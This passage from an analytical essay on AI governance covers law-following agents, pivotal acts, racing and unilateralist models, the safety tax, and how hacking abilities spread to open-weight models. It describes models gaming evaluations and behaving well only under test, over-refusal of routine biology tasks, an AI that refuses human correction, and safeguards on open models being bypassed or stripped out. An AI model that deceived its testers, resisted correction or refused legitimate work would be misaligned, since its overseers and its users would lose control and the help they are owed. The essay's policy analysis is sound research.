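Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and court decisions and reason about them with some reliability. They would not require an agent to obey every law, since murder and constitutional violations matter much more than jaywalking, and an agent may sometimes have to act when the law is unclear.

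The case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest in government. A would-be tyrant needs officials, soldiers and clerks, and some of them may refuse an unlawful order. If AI agents that obey every order replace these people, that protection disappears. Proponents therefore want the state to test whether an agent follows the law before letting it do sensitive government work. They are less certain what to require of private companies.

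The same reasoning applies to an AI laboratory. A reckless director used to need engineers, who might object, resign or warn the authorities. An AI workforce removes this obstacle unless the AI systems can refuse too. If they reliably refused to break the law, the state would also need fewer inspectors to watch them.

But a law-following programmer refuses only what the law forbids, and current law forbids very little AI development. Under California's SB 53, it might decline to help a large company release a model without the required safety documents, but it would have no legal reason to reject a dangerous project that had them. A company could also train its models to refuse projects the company considers reckless. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to rely on law wherever possible, because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes over what it means, whereas AI developers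 are a tiny and unrepresentative group. This advantage is much smaller in a dictatorship, where following the law may mean helping the dictator.

A developer using open weights can choose a model that does not refuse, retrain one that does, or download one of the thousands of versions from which somebody has already removed the refusals. The developer may not have to accept a much worse programmer, since the best open models rival the closed ones on at least one public coding test. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves expect a market for AI henchmen.

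They suggest making it an offence to possess a henchman, having government agents refuse to deal with uncertified agents, and having manufacturers make chips that run only certified ones. The chips would be the most effective measure, but people could still run uncertified agents on the ordinary processors they already own. Refusals built into closed models can therefore restrain the companies that make them and the customers who depend on them, but not a determined developer with suitable hardware and a downloaded model.

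Also, if millions of agents followed the same law, whoever interpreted it would have great power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge's mistaken ruling could change every agent's behaviour at once, and propose that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country hear such cases first.

### Russell's objection to a war between machines

Russell would use beneficial AI against malicious AI, but he finds little comfort in people sheltering from a war between superintelligent machines, even with some of the machines on their side. People would have no influence on the result. The machines on their side might lose, and even if they won, the fighting could kill many people.

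Defenders of AI policing can reply that both plans aim to prevent such a battle. A pivotal act would stop hostile systems before anyone finished them, which is also what Russell wants, and Carlsmith's repairs would mostly take place before an attack. This is a good reply when the trusted system is far ahead. But when two projects are almost equal, trying to stop the rival in time could start the battle that Russell fears.

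Russell's own design would also slow the police down, because his machines ask permission when they are unsure and let people switch them off. A police force of such machines would have to wait for human answers, while its opponent would not. One of the few options Byrnes considers feasible is a friendly AI that does not accept human correction. It would respond faster, but people could not stop it if its builders had made a mistake.

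### Who has the right to shut down other projects?

Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, agrees that humanity should have ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, for example if a dangerous system escaped onto the internet. But he objects to AI companies planning to do this themselves. A company that invaded its competitors' property would be frightening even if its system worked, and the system might be deceiving the company. Bostrom also warns about a bad singleton, meaning a single world authority. People can leave a country that adopts ruinous policies, and other countries can overtake it, but nobody could escape a world authority that went wrong, and good surveillance might make it permanent.

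Bostrom also offers a partial answer, since a singleton could be a democracy whose inhabitants choose its goals. A single authority therefore need not be a tyranny, but this does not give a private laboratory the right to create a singleton. A commenter on Critch's essay replied more bluntly that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour a pivotal act usually do so because they expect governments and the United Nations to do nothing.

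Critch thinks they give up on governments too early. Before a company has an AI capable of shutting down its rivals, it will probably have weaker systems with surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. Events in 2026 partly support him, because the American government intervened once it saw the hacking abilities of new models. But its action against Anthropic was hasty and covered only one company's closed models, which gives pessimists some reason to doubt that governments will regulate AI well.

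### Racing for the lead

A plan that needs a large lead encourages everyone to race. Critch argues that even intending to shut down competitors causes harm, long before anyone has the technology to do it. A laboratory with this plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. When staff left, competitors would learn of the plan, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and take more risks to get ahead. If the laboratory won, its staff would feel pressure to use their new power before anyone could stop them.

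A race between countries to build AI could lead to war. In 2024, an official American commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans, and Rendall and colleagues warn that at most one country can win such a race. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before that happened.

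The usual reply is that the race will happen anyway, and that a careful developer who drops out leaves the lead to a careless one. Karnofsky's hypothetical company Magma may deploy a misaligned system if it hurries, but a less cautious company may do so if Magma waits. The reply has some merit, but it assumes that the careful developer will stay careful under pressure. Carlsmith, who considers saving the slowdown for the sweet spot, admits that a promise to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment deserves scepticism.

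His modest plan gives developers less reason to race, because trusted systems can do useful work without a decisive lead. They must still keep up with the unsafe systems they guard against. But a laboratory can share its software repairs with competitors and foreign governments without threatening them, which would be hard to do with a machine that melts their chips.

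## Would developers use a safe method without being forced?

A laboratory gives up little by sharing software repairs, but building its own systems by a safe design method may take months of extra work or reduce their performance. Researchers call the extra expense, delay or lost performance of building a system safely the "safety tax". If the method carried no safety tax, or made products sell better, most companies would adopt it without any law, and regulators could concentrate on the few developers who want to do harm.

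The tax can be negative. OpenAI's GPT-3 had absorbed a lot of basic medical knowledge, but users found it hard to extract because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text, not to help people. Training a model to follow instructions makes it better aligned and easier to sell. Other measures, such as a filter that blocks a biologist's legitimate question, make a product worse for some customers.

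### Products that fail and products that seem safe

The GPT-3 example comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which gives the case for optimism and then explains why it may fail. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying, so few would die in crashes. Likewise, if developers could not give house-cleaning robots the right goals, few families would buy a robot that might kill their cat. Companies also pay for failures after a sale. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and customers cancelled orders worth tens of billions more. Executives who release a system that could kill everyone also put their own families at risk.

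Carlsmith worries more about systems whose faults stay hidden. He thinks a capable system that never seeks power against its makers' wishes may be much harder to build than one that does so only in some situations and looks attractive until then. Customers can punish only the faults they notice, and they cannot see how a system will behave in a situation nobody has tested. A system with aims of its own would also have a reason to behave well in tests, because release would give it more influence.

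Even people who know about the danger may accept it. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies, but would seize power if that got them more food. During a pandemic, many people would want to use them anyway. Politicians and companies that refused the chimpanzees' help would lose to rivals that accepted it.

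A good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it was when Carlsmith wrote. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. This does not show that any model on sale has hidden plans.

Competition can make matters worse, though Carlsmith points out that it does not always. Drug companies gain a lot by being first to market, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability prevent it. But this example is a poor argument for leaving AI developers alone, because regulation and liability are both ways of forcing companies to be careful.

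### A race that rewards cutting corners

How much safety would competing developers choose if nobody forced them? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, answered this for a simple mathematical race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
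3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. If µ is 2, the strongest possible team is 2 points ahead of the weakest, while a team that abandons all precautions gains 1 point.

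Suppose that five teams compete, *e* is 1, µ is 2, and no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them begin with total safety. One team considers lowering its safety level by 0.01, which would raise its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth nothing, so the team would gain 0.005 on average. The cut would also add a 1% chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in five, so the added risk would take away only 0.002 on average. The cut is worthwhile, and the other teams reach the same conclusion.

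They keep cutting until the gain equals the cost. As safety falls, a win becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.4, another cut of 0.01 gains 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002, which is exactly what it costs. No team can then do better by changing its choice alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. The general solution is

*s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if µ is at least *en*

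The winner in this example therefore has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. With only two teams, each would win half the time, so the loss from a first cut in safety would be 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. That equals the gain, so both teams would keep total safety. Adding teams raises the risk because each team wins less often and so is less likely to cause a disaster through its own carelessness, while a small cut in safety still improves its chances of winning by as much as before.

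Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

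Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when they need to gamble. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it gives up precautions. If every team's capability is public, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 points ahead in capability has to reduce its safety level to 0.3, because otherwise a runner-up with no precautions could overtake it.

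There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. More teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

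AI companies publish test scores with each new model, so the real race is closest to the last row of the table. The result suggests that frequent public rankings of AI models may have a downside. It concerns knowledge of capability, so it is not an argument against laws that make companies publish their safety plans.

A safety method that lowered performance less could also reduce the risk in this race. A team loses one point of score for each point of safety. Halving that loss would have the same effect on the teams' choices as doubling µ. In the five-team race with an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%, and cutting the loss by 60% would bring it to zero. But if all capabilities were public, the same 60% cut would still leave a 39% chance of disaster. To avoid disaster, the loss would therefore have to be much smaller in a close public race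 than in a race where nobody knows who is ahead.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the modelled race has only one winner and no customers or courts punish a careless team. Real developers can come second and still earn billions, so they have less reason to take risks. But governments may act as if only one country can win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warn that a race between countries could lower safety standards and weaken regulation. The belief that only one country can win raises enmity even if it is false. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

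### When well-meaning developers disagree

Even without rivalry, one developer's misjudgment could cause harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can start a project alone, and each must estimate whether it will do more good than harm. If the project is harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one member is too optimistic, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

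Suppose a project has a true value of −1. Each judge's estimate is wrong by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and a judge goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. A single judge goes ahead by mistake if the estimate is too high by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five independent judges, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. With ten it is 82%. The calculation is the same as for *n* developers who may each build an unsafe system, but here the danger comes entirely from honest mistakes.

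Similarly, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm, and they became the country's most hated pests. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine thought this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

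Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern well, because one company can do it alone and nobody can undo it. Several companies may decide that a model with certain abilities is too dangerous to publish, but their restraint achieves little if another company sincerely disagrees and publishes one.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The simplest is for the judges to share their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. This may fail if the judges do not know who the others are or if the evidence is dangerous to share. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

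Judges who cannot talk to one another can still require a higher estimate before acting. A judge's decision to go ahead changes the outcome only if all the others have decided against the project, so each judge should consider what the project is probably worth if the others are less hopeful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for projects whose true values average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. With two judges, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1. For four judges, the higher threshold cuts the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from about 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

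The last remedy is to let the group decide. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), has the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Judges may keep their own opinions, but they follow a shared rule when they act. Even a silly rule would help. If only the tallest of five judges could decide, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote would reduce it to about 3%. The paper recommends following existing laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone. Its example is a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for easily misused information after two studies raised fears about biological weapons.

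*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse affects some groups of independent agents less than others, because agents who know they are fallible act more cautiously. This is a fair correction, and the higher threshold depends on the same idea, but this caution helps only if the most optimistic developer also knows it is fallible. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without permission often do good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker where a single mistake could be catastrophic and permanent.

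The 58% figure, like the formula for unsafe builds, is based on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If all five judges always agreed, the chance of a wrong decision would fall back to 16%. The curse can also work in reverse, when one member blocks a good plan that needs everyone. If ten developers agree to slow down provided all of them take part, one that wrongly thinks the delay is unnecessary can keep the other nine from slowing down.

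### What companies have done without being forced

Many developers have taken some precautions voluntarily. Bengio, Clare and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025, when few laws required them. Several also added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic accepted a delay in selling the model widely, which is one form of safety tax.

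Other developers have done much less. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. But it refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could be used for both research and weapons.

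The assessment by NIST, the US standards agency, was more mixed. It found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. But it found that the model might resist some attacks, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), better than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST and SaferAI agree about hacking. On biology, NIST's wording implies that the model blocked some questions, whereas SaferAI recorded no refusals, perhaps because the two organisations used different tasks.

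Z.ai took more care with its next model. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. After the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, their result suggests that the voluntary delay was too short or that Z.ai did too little work during it.

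Open-weight developers have a weaker incentive to build good safeguards, because users can remove them. Customers may prefer a model that does not refuse, as Hugging Face's security team did after the July 2026 break-in.

Closed developers also differ from one another. *ABC-Bench* (2026) included a task about evading the checks that companies make on DNA orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused this task every time, even though the prompt concealed its harmful purpose. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is also closed, but it rarely refused any of the benchmark's tasks, and the same was true of the open models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. So a company that keeps its weights private has the opportunity to enforce safeguards, but may not take it.

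Voluntary assessments also let companies grade their own models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the developer's model as having a "Limited" effect on four severe risks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer compared Beam with 12 open models, including GLM-5.3. Such comparisons are useful, but they could gradually lower standards. If each developer considers only how much danger its model adds to what people can already download, one careless release makes the next dangerous model look acceptable.

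Almost all of this evidence concerns safeguards against misuse. A company might neglect these safeguards and still work hard to prevent misalignment, because a model that ignores customers' instructions is difficult to sell.

### Agreements between competitors

If every laboratory would accept the safety tax as long as its rivals did too, they could agree to accept it together. Antitrust law makes this risky because it restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they supply, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like one.

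Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

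The subscribers may lose, since several executives can favour a slowdown without having agreed to one. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such statements and meetings. That would make both problems harder to solve, because competitors in a race need to trust one another before they can slow down together, and well-meaning developers need to discuss their evidence before one of them acts alone. Companies can probably share test methods or accident reports with less legal risk than release dates. A government could remove much of the difficulty by setting one safety standard for all companies, but then they would no longer be acting voluntarily.

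### Measuring the safety tax

Researchers have begun to measure how often safeguards obstruct legitimate work, which is one part of the tax. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents routine biology tasks, adapted from published research, and "red-team" tasks, which imitate a misuser who avoids suspicious words. The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly every agent refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks.

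Losing up to three-quarters of ordinary requests is a serious burden for a biologist, and blocking them adds little safety if a careful attacker gets through more easily. Much of this burden may be avoidable. With GPT-5.5, automatic checks on the developer's servers blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4% after reasoning about them. Better filters could therefore make the product both safer and more useful.

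*CyberDualEval* (2026) offers a finer measure for computer security. It separates analysing a flaw, writing code to prove that the flaw exists, and carrying out an attack. It then scores an answer by how much of the remaining work towards a real attack it would save. A developer can use this to see whether a safeguard blocks dangerous help or only hinders defenders.

Neither test measures what developers give up by aligning their AI, and nobody can measure all of it until a complete method for designing aligned AI exists. Researchers could still test a partial method. A developer would take one half-trained model and finish training it twice with the same amount of compute, once with the method and once without. An outside evaluator would compare the time, money and performance of the two versions. Customers would then use both at the same price, without knowing which was which, and the evaluator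 would count how many preferred each one.

The evaluator should also plant hidden faults in some copies and see whether customers or professional testers find them. This would test Carlsmith's main worry directly. If buyers cannot tell a safe system from one that only seems safe, they will not pay more for the safe one, however much they value safety.

How much the delay matters depends on the developer's lead. A company five months ahead of its nearest rival could use a method that takes two extra weeks and stay in first place, but it would fall behind if the method took six extra months. Evaluators would also have to repeat the experiment with each generation of models, because the tax may grow as systems become harder to understand. If customers preferred the safe version and the delay stayed well below the usual lead, governments could leave most companies to adopt the method voluntarily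 and concentrate on careless and malicious developers. If customers preferred the unsafe version or could not tell the difference, even a responsible company would need a rule that also bound its competitors.

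## How fast does powerful AI spread beyond the leading laboratories?

The faster an ability spreads beyond the leading laboratories, the more competitors a safety rule has to bind. If the spread takes ten years, regulators can concentrate on a few companies during that time, but if it takes five months, many other developers will have the ability before a legislature can pass a law.

### How an ability reaches other developers

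Powerful AI spreads fastest when developers publish a model's weights. When Z.ai or Moonshot does this, anyone with suitable hardware can use all of the model's capabilities the same day. A thief or a disloyal employee can also spread a closed model's weights, though often to fewer people.

Powerful AI can also spread without access to a model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a closed model's answers. People whom a company has barred can buy access to its model through someone else's account, until the company notices and closes the account. A developer can also build an equally capable model independently, which gets cheaper every year.

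*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these routes as a race. Each has a constant chance of succeeding each year, and whichever succeeds first delivers the ability. Suppose there are three routes, and each would take three years on average if it were the only one. Each succeeds at a rate of one third per year, so their combined rate is one per year and the average wait is one year. If a government closed one route completely, the average wait would rise only to a year and a half. The model treats the routes as independent, so it leaves out discoveries that would speed up several of them at once.

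Withholding a model also delays some people more than others. A state's hackers can try every way of getting a substitute, while a lone criminal may have to wait for somebody to publish the weights. Under rates that Commey assumes for illustration, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still be without one. Nobody has measured the real rates.

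### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Chip makers sell more computing power per dollar each year, and researchers find designs and training methods that need fewer operations. Later developers also avoid repeating many of the first developer's failed experiments.

Suppose that training a model with a certain ability costs $100 million and that this cost halves every eight months. It would fall to about $1.6 million after four years and about $24,000 after eight.

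The eight months match an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If it halved every five months, the $100 million model would cost about $130,000 after four years. If it halved every 14 months, the model would cost about $9 million. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall, which implies a halving time of about seven and a half months. Both rates cover only better methods, so cheaper chips would lower the cost further.

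The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, published more recent figures for the cost of running a model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, which include any profit the company makes, so they probably exaggerate the fall in the underlying cost.

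### Why few can lead and many can follow

When training gets cheaper, more developers can afford a given ability, and every developer gets more ability for the same money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. The performance effect helps the richest developers too, so they stay ahead of small developers and usually reach new abilities first.

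For example, suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and a follower spends $10 million. With a halving time of eight months, each dollar buys eight times as much after two years. The follower can then train a model that would have cost $80 million at the start, while the leader can train one that would have cost $8 billion. The follower would need almost four and a half years to afford the leader's original model, and by then the leader would have trained a more advanced one.

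Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers should test their models for dangerous abilities and share what they find, because these abilities will normally appear in their models first. That would help governments prepare during the adaptation buffer, before the abilities spread. The buffer may be short, since Toner says a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

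At this rate, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by about 40% in six months, so a company that relied only on falling costs to match a leader's model after six months would have to spend about 60% of what the leader spent. Any developer that follows this closely probably has a lot of compute or has taken a shortcut such as distillation. Small developers would need years to train the same model themselves, but they get the ability at once if a large follower publishes its model's weights.

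### How far behind are open-weight models?

To measure the gap, evaluators usually find an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and count the months between the two releases.

AISI gave several models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded novice to work for an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from February, a gap of four months. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated computer networks. In one, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open models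 released between January and September 2025.

The US government's AI evaluators, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, reached similar results. Their *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, again a gap of four months. In overall ability it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (programming the part of a website users see). Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, found K3 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 was only 49 days older than K3, according to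 scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. GPT-5.5 was about three months older.

K3 did much worse on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics. It scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, according to data from the research group Epoch AI reported by The Decoder.

The two governments also tested K3's hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and measures how close it comes to a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, K3 completed 17 of the 32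 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in an earlier AISI test, so on this measure K3 was about five months behind.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. NIST put it around four months behind the leading American systems at hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that, among closed models, Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which was eight months older.

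| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | releases from January to September 2025 | hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | long simulated attacks | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall ability | 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | overall ability | 1.5–3 months |
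| NIST | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 4 months |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | long simulated attacks | 8 months |

Two tests from November 2026 suggest that the gap between open and closed models on some hacking tasks is now small. In a test by the firm Vals, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in attacks on simulated corporate networks, compared with 81% for Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI gives only to trusted partners. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, while one with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in the other test, by the Israeli company A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any of five closed models. Those five came from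 Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test did not include Anthropic's models.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between open and closed models depends partly on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Models can also memorize software that appeared in their training data. Irregular reviewed successful runs in which GLM-5.3 found flaws planted in open-source code, and the model had drawn on memorized code in about 80% of them. Irregular saw closed models do this too, so memorization does not bias the comparison in only one direction.

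Open models also seem to lag further on long tasks than on short ones. AISI warns that this evidence is weaker, because it comes from only a few simulated networks and because a model may stall either from lack of hacking skill or from difficulty carrying out a long plan.

Distillation may make performance more uneven. The Decoder suggested distillation as a reason for K3's weak results in writing exploits (code that turns a flaw into an attack). A closed model that refuses to write exploits gives developers who copy it few examples to train on, which would leave the copy weaker at exploits than at web design. This explanation is plausible, but the test scores cannot confirm it.

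Estimates of the gap also depend on how the models are tested. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's benchmark scores come from K3 working at maximum effort, usually writing far more text per task than its American rivals. He puts K3 at least four months behind, and more likely six. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. All these estimates start from a closed model's release or announcement, but a laboratory may have had the model for months before that. The real gap between the best private model and the best public weights is longer by that amount.

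A gap measured in months can also shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability, measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the slower rate, a lead of six to ten months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models can. At the faster rate, a lead of four to seven months means they can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. By this measure, open models have not gained on closed models. But a hospital that has to repair its software before criminals get a dangerous model needs to know the gap in months.

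### Claude Mythos as a natural experiment

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted its release. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, only the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. The restriction created a natural experiment in how long an ability stays scarce when its developer publishes neither the weights nor a service that anyone can use.

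AISI initially tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later version succeeded in six of ten attempts. The network had no defenders or security software, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-protected company.

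Anthropic expected many other companies to have models similar to Mythos within six to 12 months. In July, Drew Dennison, whose company Semgrep had tested GLM-5.2, told SC Media that no open model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and published its weights after a two-week delay. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance.

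An open-weight model matched Mythos at writing exploits four to five months after the announcement, sooner than Anthropic had expected. Anthropic ran this test itself, but NIST's estimate of a four-month lag also implies that GLM-5.3, released in August, was roughly level with the best American models from April.

ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location. To test whether GLM-5.3 could also find flaws, Anthropic's researchers used it to look for unknown ones. In one session, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that Epoch AI used the model to build a similar attack on the Firefox browser.

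The evidence on long attacks is weaker. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July, so an open developer had partly reproduced that ability, though less reliably, after little more than three months. GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten for Irregular, although the two tests were not identical. GLM-5.3 had matched an April model on one important skill, but the leading models had improved since then.

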